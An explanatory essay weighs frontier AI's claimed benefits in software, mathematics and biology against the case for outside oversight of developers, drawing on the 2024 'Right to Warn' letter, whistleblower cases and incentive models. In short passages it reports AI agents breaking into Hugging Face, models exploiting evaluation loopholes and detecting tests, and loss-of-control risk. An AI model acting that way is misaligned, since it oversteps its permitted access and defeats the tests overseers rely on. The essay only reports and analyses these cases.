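# The benefits of frontier AI and the case for external oversight of its developers

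## How can someone expect great benefits from AI and still want outside oversight?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses the term "general-purpose" for models that can do many different kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images and programming. The cutoff for "most capable" is a matter of convention, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at one year behind the state of the art. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

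Many people expect great benefits from frontier AI and also want its developers to answer to someone outside their companies. Some of these people work or have worked for the developers.

The alternative to outside oversight is self-regulation, in which a developer writes its own safety rules, applies them and can change them. Most AI risk management still worked this way in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, a document describing how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve, and they note that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. External oversight means checks or constraints imposed by people the developer does not control. A government agency that can block a release would count. So would a private auditor with no legal powers, although Brundage and colleagues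 warn that developers can currently do much to shape the timing, scope and publication of such assessments, which makes them much less independent than they appear.

A frequent flyer may think cheap flights are one of the best things about modern life and still not want the airline to be the only judge of whether its aircraft are safe. Her support for a safety regulator doesn't mean she dislikes flying. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that frontier models in the United States should go through technical testing and auditing, as aeroplanes do under the Federal Aviation Administration, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that falls short.

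The comparison with aviation is imperfect. An AI developer resembles an aircraft manufacturer more than an airline. Aviation officials also know fairly well what a dangerous aircraft looks like, whereas for AI, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly but evidence about risks arrives slowly. Officials therefore risk entrenching ineffective measures if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

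### The letter of June 2024

The best-known statement of the combined position is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, by TIME's count. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Six stayed anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of an AI developer to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

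Kokotajlo's case gives some idea of what the signatories had in mind. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. The company backed down after press coverage.

The letter fits on a page and its reasoning goes by quickly. Here are its premises one by one:

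1. AI could bring humanity benefits without precedent.
2. It also carries serious risks. These run from deeper inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to loss of control (an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it), which could end in human extinction.
3. People can reduce these risks adequately, given enough guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public.
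4. Developers have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.
5. Developers know things that outsiders do not: what their systems can and cannot do, how well the protective measures work, how likely the various harms are. They have only weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share it with civil society.
6. Special governance structures inside a company do not cure the problem.

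The signatories do not say which structures they mean. At the time, OpenAI had just set one up, a Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder pointed out that its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the committee would presumably have to examine.

The support for these premises is uneven. The letter has nine references for the claim about risks, three each to statements by AI companies, governments and other experts. It has none for the claim about benefits or for the third premise, that the risks can be reduced. The signatories write only that they are "hopeful" about the third premise, and they do not promise that good regulation will make AI safe. They give no probability and do not say how much guidance would be enough or what level of remaining risk they would accept as adequate.

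### Which conclusion rests on which premise

Several conclusions come out of this list, and they need different premises.

The conclusion that developers should not be the only judges of their own safety follows from the seriousness of the risks, the developers' financial incentives and private information, and the weakness of their internal governance. It doesn't depend on AI's benefits, so it could be accepted by someone who thought AI nearly useless or someone who wanted to shut the whole industry down.

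The conclusion that frontier AI is worth building despite its risks depends on both very large benefits and a realistic prospect of reducing those risks. The benefits alone cannot justify that conclusion when the signatories themselves consider extinction a possible outcome.

Together, these lead to the position "build it, under outside oversight". But that position also depends on a premise the signatories leave unstated, that outsiders with information and authority would do better than the developers do now. This is not obvious, because the same gap in information that makes self-regulation hard to trust also makes a regulator's job hard. In his June essay, Amodei writes that regulators often lack the knowledge to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can end up both burdensome and ineffective, a worry he names after the economist Friedrich Hayek. He used to think this was a strong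 reason for governments to ask only for transparency, but by mid-2026 he thought the risks were definite enough to justify binding tests.

The signatories, writing two years earlier, did not get as far as binding tests. They wanted first to get the information out.

### The four demands

Their practical argument goes like this. So long as no effective government oversight exists, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold developers accountable to the public. Broad confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies, which may be the very ones failing to act. Ordinary whistleblower law gives little help, because it focuses on illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They therefore asked developers to commit to four principles:

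1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let employees take concerns about risk to the public or to any of those bodies, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
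4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories qualify the last of these by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first try an adequate anonymous channel once one exists. Until then, they want employees to stay free to go to the public.

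The letter's four principles all concern employees' freedom to speak. None would require a model to pass a test, give an auditor access or allow an agency to stop a release, and the signatories address companies, not legislatures. *Certified Safe* (2024), by contrast, sketches a regime in which frontier models need official approval. It includes the letter's first demand almost word for word, as one recommendation among many, to support enforcement, since officials can hardly act on dangerous conduct if the people who see it are afraid of losing their equity.

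Free speech for staff also matters to private overseers, such as an outside reviewer checking whether a developer follows its own safety rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) raises the possibility that employees with confidentiality agreements will hold back for fear of breaching them. The reviewer would then learn only what management chose to show. Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who represented the signatories for free, called employees "an important line of safety defense" in remarks that TIME reprinted.

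The developers' response has been partial. OpenAI replied in 2024 that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also had an anonymous integrity hotline, but a company hotline does not by itself give employees a way to reach regulators or an independent body.

The law has not filled the gap either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter and notes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the large models. California's SB 53 protects some safety disclosures, but Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for broader protection, object that it covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They prefer a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover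 reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still pending when Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was a difficult test of the demands. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and that an internal investigation confirmed they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relays a report in the *Wall Street Journal*.

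The researchers deny wrongdoing. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article that Alex Turner and Amber Scorah co-wrote, gives their side. Korbak had been a point of contact for independent evaluators looking into the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Wang said she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to third-party safety organisations.

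If the researchers are right, their dismissal conflicts with the third demand, which would let staff take concerns about risk to an independent organisation. If OpenAI is right, that demand's exception for trade secrets might cover what it did. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI did not identify the information in question, and Koch and his co-writers are not neutral judges, since they help AI whistleblowers. The case illustrates the premise about private information, because the public has to rely on one side's account.

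People are still making the stopgap argument of 2024. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman, until independent oversight exists, to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and maintain the company's pause on its models. In December Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argued that events now move too fast to wait for legislation, which leaves objecting staff, journalists and informed critics to apply pressure in the meantime.

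### Risk as something people can change

The third premise, the hope, takes up one sentence of the letter, but Amodei has made it the centre of his case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with some fixed probability of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. So how developers build AI matters, as well as whether they build it.

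Amodei has held some version of this view for a while. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarised his January 2026 essay as saying that disaster was plausible but not inevitable. In September, he called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). That essay discusses both the hoped-for cures and growth and the dangers, and adds that commercial competition can make the dangers worse.

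Amodei's November essay makes a much stronger claim than the letter. The signatories were hopeful that people could reduce the risks adequately, while Amodei writes that with the right choices "we can make them very small". His company, Anthropic, has no good justification for existing other than this claim. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. thezvi grants that careless developers can certainly make things much worse, and that safeguards do solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build much more powerful AI safely, or why Anthropic would notice if it could not.

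A simple sum shows why so much depends on this. Let *B* be the value of AI's benefits if all goes well, *L* the harm if there is a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of catastrophe when developers regulate themselves. With outside oversight the probability is *q*, and the oversight costs *c*. Assume that a catastrophe also wipes out the benefits. Then the expected value of building AI is

- without oversight: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*
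- with oversight: (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* − *c*

Subtract one from the other, and oversight is worth having when (*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*) > *c*.

*B* is on the left-hand side because a catastrophe would deprive the world of AI's benefits as well as doing harm. A person who expects more from AI therefore has more reason to accept the burden of oversight. As a made-up example, suppose the benefits are worth 100, the harm from a catastrophe is 300, the burden of oversight is 10, and oversight cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. Building without oversight is then worth 60, and building with it is worth 82. Doubling the benefits raises these values to 150 and 180, so the advantage of oversight grows from 22 to 30.

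However, if the main drawback of oversight is delay, that drawback also grows with the benefits. Suppose the delay loses a fraction *d* of them. When the benefits are very large compared with the harm from a catastrophe, oversight is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than *d*. An optimist can therefore coherently oppose a slow and clumsy regime while supporting a quick one.

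Now suppose that oversight hardly changes the probability at all. In the example, with the risk stuck at 10%, oversight simply subtracts 10 from a value of 60. The middle position drops out and the two rival conclusions are left:

- If the risk is small, the benefits justify leaving developers alone, a view close to that of President Trump, who rejected a slowdown in September 2026 on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports.
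- If the risk is large, it justifies stopping, which is the thought behind the call to prohibit superintelligence that, according to CyberScoop, both Bengio and Hinton signed (Russell, the letter's other endorser, described it in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban "in the usual sense").

Oversight could also increase the benefits of AI, and this argument doesn't depend on the risk of a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues point out that misuse and malfunctions erode trust and hold back adoption. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals and other high-stakes settings, where buyers want evidence from someone other than the seller. Oversight would then raise *B* in the sum as well as lower the risk. This seems plausible, though so far it rests largely on analogy with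 other industries.

Even if Amodei is right that the risk depends on choices, that alone does not justify outside oversight. A developer could agree with him and conclude that it should choose well, without outside interference. Ruling out that conclusion requires the premises about incentives and private information, which Amodei accepts to a degree. He writes that "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," a line thezvi quotes with approval.

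The fact that AI's effects depend on people's choices doesn't settle how strong the oversight should be, either. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the idea that technology determines its own course. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this doesn't require drastic intervention. They favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harms, and warn that policies designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do damage if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology.

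Oversight might fail to lower the risk for several reasons. Perhaps nobody knows how to make far more capable systems safe, in which case auditing a developer against the industry's best practice holds it to too low a standard. thezvi thinks something like this is already true. Overseers may also be unable to see what they need to see. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Brundage and colleagues describe a level of audit that could rule out serious deception by the company, but say it is not yet feasible. Finally, the danger may come from developers beyond the overseers' reach. Amodei gives a version of this worry, about authoritarian states, as one reason against a pause.

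Any of these would weaken the hope of getting the benefits at an acceptable level of risk. Oversight would still be needed to find out that the risk was not coming down. In the November essay, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. If only the company's own staff assess this, the promise depends on the company reaching a conclusion that would end its business.

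## How well supported are the promised benefits?

The signatories of the 2024 letter gave no evidence for their claim that AI could bring unprecedented benefits. By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence, but most of it was for benefits far smaller than those promised. Researchers have measured large gains in how much code software developers produce. AI companies have announced discoveries in mathematics and biology that outside experts are still checking. The promised cures and very fast economic growth remain forecasts.

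### The forecasts

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". He added that it could greatly accelerate economic growth, create a world of abundance and bring a renaissance of democracy and freedom. He gave no probability for the forecast about disease, and he didn't specify whether a cure counts once it works in a trial or only once patients can get it.

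In his June essay, Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes 7–8 years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. Even at seven years, a drug that reaches patients in 2031 must have entered the pipeline by 2024, and one that reaches them in 2036 must enter it by 2029. So a forecast of cures between 2031 and 2036 depends on faster approval as well as better science, unless most of the cures are already in the pipeline.

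Amodei's earlier forecast was instead about the speed of progress. In a 2024 essay quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology into 5–10 years, a speedup of roughly ten times. Someone could accept this and still doubt that most major diseases would be curable by the end of that period, since nobody knows what human biologists would have achieved by 2100 without AI.

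His case for rapid growth depends on AI being able to do most cognitive tasks far better than people. In the June essay, he argues that such AI will speed up science, technology and the running of companies, and help build better AI. He thought such systems were likely if capabilities kept rising with computing power for another year or two.

### Software: much more code, somewhat more software

The best evidence so far comes from software, because developers leave a record of most of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. Apparent non-users from the same year would have made a poor comparison, since many were probably using AI privately.

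The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that take a task and work on it alone. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (a commit is a recorded set of changes to the code). But the gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product:

| Stage | Output with all three generations of tools, relative to output without them |
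|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and neither easily replaces the other. Ten times as much code doesn't help much if the reviewer reads no faster. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25.

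A simplified example shows how tight a constraint that is. Let *A* be what the AI tools supply to one stage and *H* the human effort there, with equal weights (an assumption made only for the example). An elasticity of 0.25 then gives an output of

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

With *A* and *H* both at 1, output is 1. Doubling *A* raises output to 1.21, but raising *A* without limit takes output only to 1.26. Output can go higher only if the people at that stage become more productive or AI takes over some of their work.

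Users seem to have gained less than developers. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, where much of the value could be.

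*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Not all of that came from AI. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the gain remains quite uncertain.

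The company was also a very favourable setting for finding gains from AI, with keen managers and no limit on spending on AI tools. Even there, adoption raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reassuringly, developers did not have to undo merged changes more often, but He and colleagues did not measure the value of the added code.

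Some other results are much weaker. In a trial cited by He and colleagues, experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers over 30 million commits and accompanies an estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' output by only 3.6%. Better tools probably explain part of the difference, since Demirer and colleagues found larger effects with each generation.

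### Company profits

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 working people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Eighty percent of those who used AI in their jobs said it had improved their productivity. Only 37% said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit. That share had barely changed in a year, although the share of organisations scaling up AI rose from 38% to 44%. About 6% both attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant. That share was also flat.

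These are opinions, and people can misjudge their own productivity. He et al. mention early coding tools that developers rated highly but that had little measurable effect. The 37% also counts organisations regardless of the size of the effect, so it would not reflect any growth in profits from AI at companies that already had some. If competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, profits will understate the benefit to society.

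Still, the survey fits the weak-link picture, in which people finish their own tasks faster but the organisation gains much less. This counts only partly against Amodei's forecast, because he is talking about systems that could do most cognitive work, including the reviewing and deciding that now cause delays. If AI can do that work too, it is no longer a weak link. But the studies do show that faster work on some tasks is a poor guide to growth in the whole economy, so the forecast has to rest on AI taking over nearly all tasks.

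### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model and together forming 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a claimed result for about 9% of the problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

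By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others need human checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals within 24 hours of release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them.

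Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but the results had been checked for only a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors that might be serious.

A Lean proof guarantees that the formal argument is sound, but somebody still has to check that the argument matches what the paper claims. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

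Opinions of the manuscripts vary widely. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have binned it.

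All this is nonetheless strong evidence that AI can do original mathematics. It was much easier to be sceptical a year earlier. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Computer-checked proofs of open problems are stronger evidence than that announcement was.

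The evidence of *benefit* is weaker. New mathematics is useful mainly when other people can understand it and build on it, and human checking is the bottleneck here, as it is with code. There is some sign of such use. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points has already inspired further work. But OpenAI could do more to let others judge. Sutherland wants it to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show what the model is good at. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical basis of particle physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

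### An enzyme system of unknown function

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a result in biology, which, unlike a mathematical proof, has to be checked in a laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic said that its model Claude had found a system with similar features "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

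Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent reported a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Human scientists then analysed the system and tested it in the laboratory. Anthropic says the computer analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

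Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he also said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that he had put drafts and analyses into his private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately, and says he could not prove it. He says the material may somehow have reached the model in training, but he thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's announcement suggests.

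Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, also points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. So the paper is better evidence of what AI can do for leading experts than of what it can do alone.

If Mestre is right, the world would probably have learned of the system soon anyway, and the time saved was small. If the two groups worked independently, the overlap also makes it more likely that the system is real. The bigger limitation is that nobody yet knows what the system does. Amodei said he suspected a new mechanism for gene editing. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. The results had not been peer-reviewed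 when Scripps News reported on them in October.

Even a useful mechanism would be a long way from a treatment. Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug from Insilico Medicine for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has got further. In 2025 Zuojun Xu, Feng Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a randomised trial with 71 patients. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo had lost about 20. That's encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and its main purpose was to test safety. It shows that AI can help to produce a plausible drug for one disease, which is far from doing so for "most major diseases".

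### Where further benefits would come from

Three different things could increase the benefits from here, and outside oversight of frontier AI would not affect them equally.

1. **Wider and better use of existing models.** In the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' gains grew as they accumulated experience with the tools. More than half of the organisations in McKinsey's survey were not yet scaling AI up.
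2. **Better future models.** The growth in effects from autocomplete to autonomous agents suggests that these matter a great deal, although He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from the effect of practice. The forecasts of cures and very fast growth depend heavily on systems more capable than today's.
3. **Faster approval and adoption in medicine and industry.** A drug candidate helps few patients until trials are finished and a regulator approves it. A factory may have to change its equipment before AI is much use there.

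The oversight at issue is mostly testing new models before release, inspecting how developers train their models, and perhaps limiting how fast capabilities advance. These measures mainly affect better future models. If a regulator delayed the next model by six months, programmers could keep using the current one and getting better at it, hospitals could still adopt it, and drug trials already under way would continue.

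Amodei makes much the same distinction in his June essay. He wants binding tests for frontier models, but in medicine and other fields that AI may accelerate, he worries more about regulators being too slow than about them missing important risks. Wanting stricter rules for AI developers is therefore consistent with wanting faster drug review.

The separation isn't perfect. Amodei's proposal would let the government reverse a release, which would take an existing model away from people who rely on it. Better models could also speed up approval, for instance if simulations become good enough to replace some animal tests, and delaying the models would then delay those faster approvals. A benefit that only a future model can bring would also arrive later if oversight slowed releases, which would hurt the people waiting for it.

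### Who gets the benefits?

Total benefits can grow while many people gain little. In the software studies, developers who produce more benefit most clearly, but even their gains are mixed. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of middle managers and ordinary staff reported at least one strain from AI, such as more stress or mental fatigue, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. AI use, however, seems to be spreading between countries, since the American lead in AI-written code is modest and shrinking.

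Job losses from AI have so far fallen short of what employers expected. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to its 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. The share expecting a reduction over the following year still rose to 39%. These figures count organisations, not jobs, so they do not show how many people lost work or whether they found other work.

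The forecasts for jobs are more worrying than the record. Amodei expects rapid growth because AI might do most cognitive work better than people, and he fears lasting job losses for the same reason. Anyone who counts his growth forecast among AI's benefits therefore has to take his forecast of job losses seriously too. In the world he describes, growth comes easily but its proceeds are hard to share, and he suggests wage insurance, incentives for employers to keep staff and, if necessary, long-term income support.

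## Why not leave oversight to the developers?

A developer already has reasons to be careful, since a disaster could ruin the company and harm its staff along with everyone else. But the company would bear only part of the harm, and the customers and investors who might reward caution can hardly see how careful a developer is. Competition between developers makes both problems worse.

### The developer's share of the cost

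Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a developer has finished a model and must choose between releasing it now and spending six more months on safety work. These numbers are invented:

- Releasing now earns the developer an extra $4 billion.
- It also gives other people $2 billion of benefits that they don't pay for.
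- It raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point.
- A catastrophe would do $1,000 billion of harm. The developer would bear $100 billion of this, because the company is worth $100 billion and cannot lose more than that.

The developer stands to gain $4 billion in extra revenue by releasing now, against an expected loss of $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), so it releases. The world as a whole gains $6 billion but takes on an expected loss of $10 billion (1% of $1,000 billion), so it would be better off if the developer waited. The same conflict arises whenever the developer's extra revenue is between $1 billion and $8 billion. It arises even though the developer is honest, estimates the risk correctly and takes its own losses seriously.

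The benefits to other people matter too. If they exceeded $6 billion, an early release would be best for everyone. Someone who thinks that most of AI's benefits go to people other than the developer could even argue that developers release models too slowly. The externality argument works only where the risk to other people outweighs the benefits to them, which is much more plausible for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon than for a slightly better translation tool.

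A company's executives may accept a risk of extinction that the public would not, even though they would die too, because they would also have a chance at enormous wealth and a place in history. Many people accept small risks of death for much less. Everyone else would face the same risk without having chosen it. The people who lead AI companies are also likely to be more optimistic than average about the danger, because people who think it is very high tend not to start AI companies.

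### Caution that nobody can see

Customers could solve part of the problem by paying more for safer models, if they could tell which models those were. Suppose that a hospital would pay $20 more per user for a carefully built model, that care costs the developer $12 per user, and that half of all developers are careful. (These numbers are invented as well.) If the hospital could recognise careful developers, each of them would gain $8 per user. But a hospital that can't tell them apart will pay only $10 extra for either kind, so the careful developer loses $2 per user and the careless one gains $10. As developers stop being careful, the hospital has less reason to pay extra. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars as his example.

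Investors, insurers and job applicants have the same difficulty. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that there is no independent way to distinguish a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. They are campaigning for a bill that would license outside verifiers, but other evidence supports them on this point.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The average was about 40. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95, and companies of that kind were consistently more open than those selling to consumers. This is roughly what one would expect if large buyers ask questions and individual users don't. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues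 suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since changed the indicators and the set of companies, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

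### Two developers in a race

In a version of the release example with two equal rivals, A and B, each developer decides whether to release early or wait. If only one releases early, it takes $4 billion of business from the other. If both do, neither gains on the other. Each early release adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin both companies, so it costs each company an expected $1 billion. The table shows each company's expected gain or loss in billions of dollars.

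| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +3 |
| **A releases early** | A: +3, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Companies A and B each do better by releasing early, whatever the other does. So both release early and lose $2 billion each, when they would have lost nothing if both had waited. Both would welcome a rule that made them both wait. A company can therefore ask for regulation and keep racing until it comes without contradicting itself.

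A could fall into this trap even if it cared only about the safety of the world. If it expected B to go ahead anyway, it might conclude that waiting would only hand the lead to a less careful company. Anthropic gave almost the same argument when it dropped its best-known promise.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out capability levels and the protections each would require, and it committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that has no general commitment to pause.

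Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

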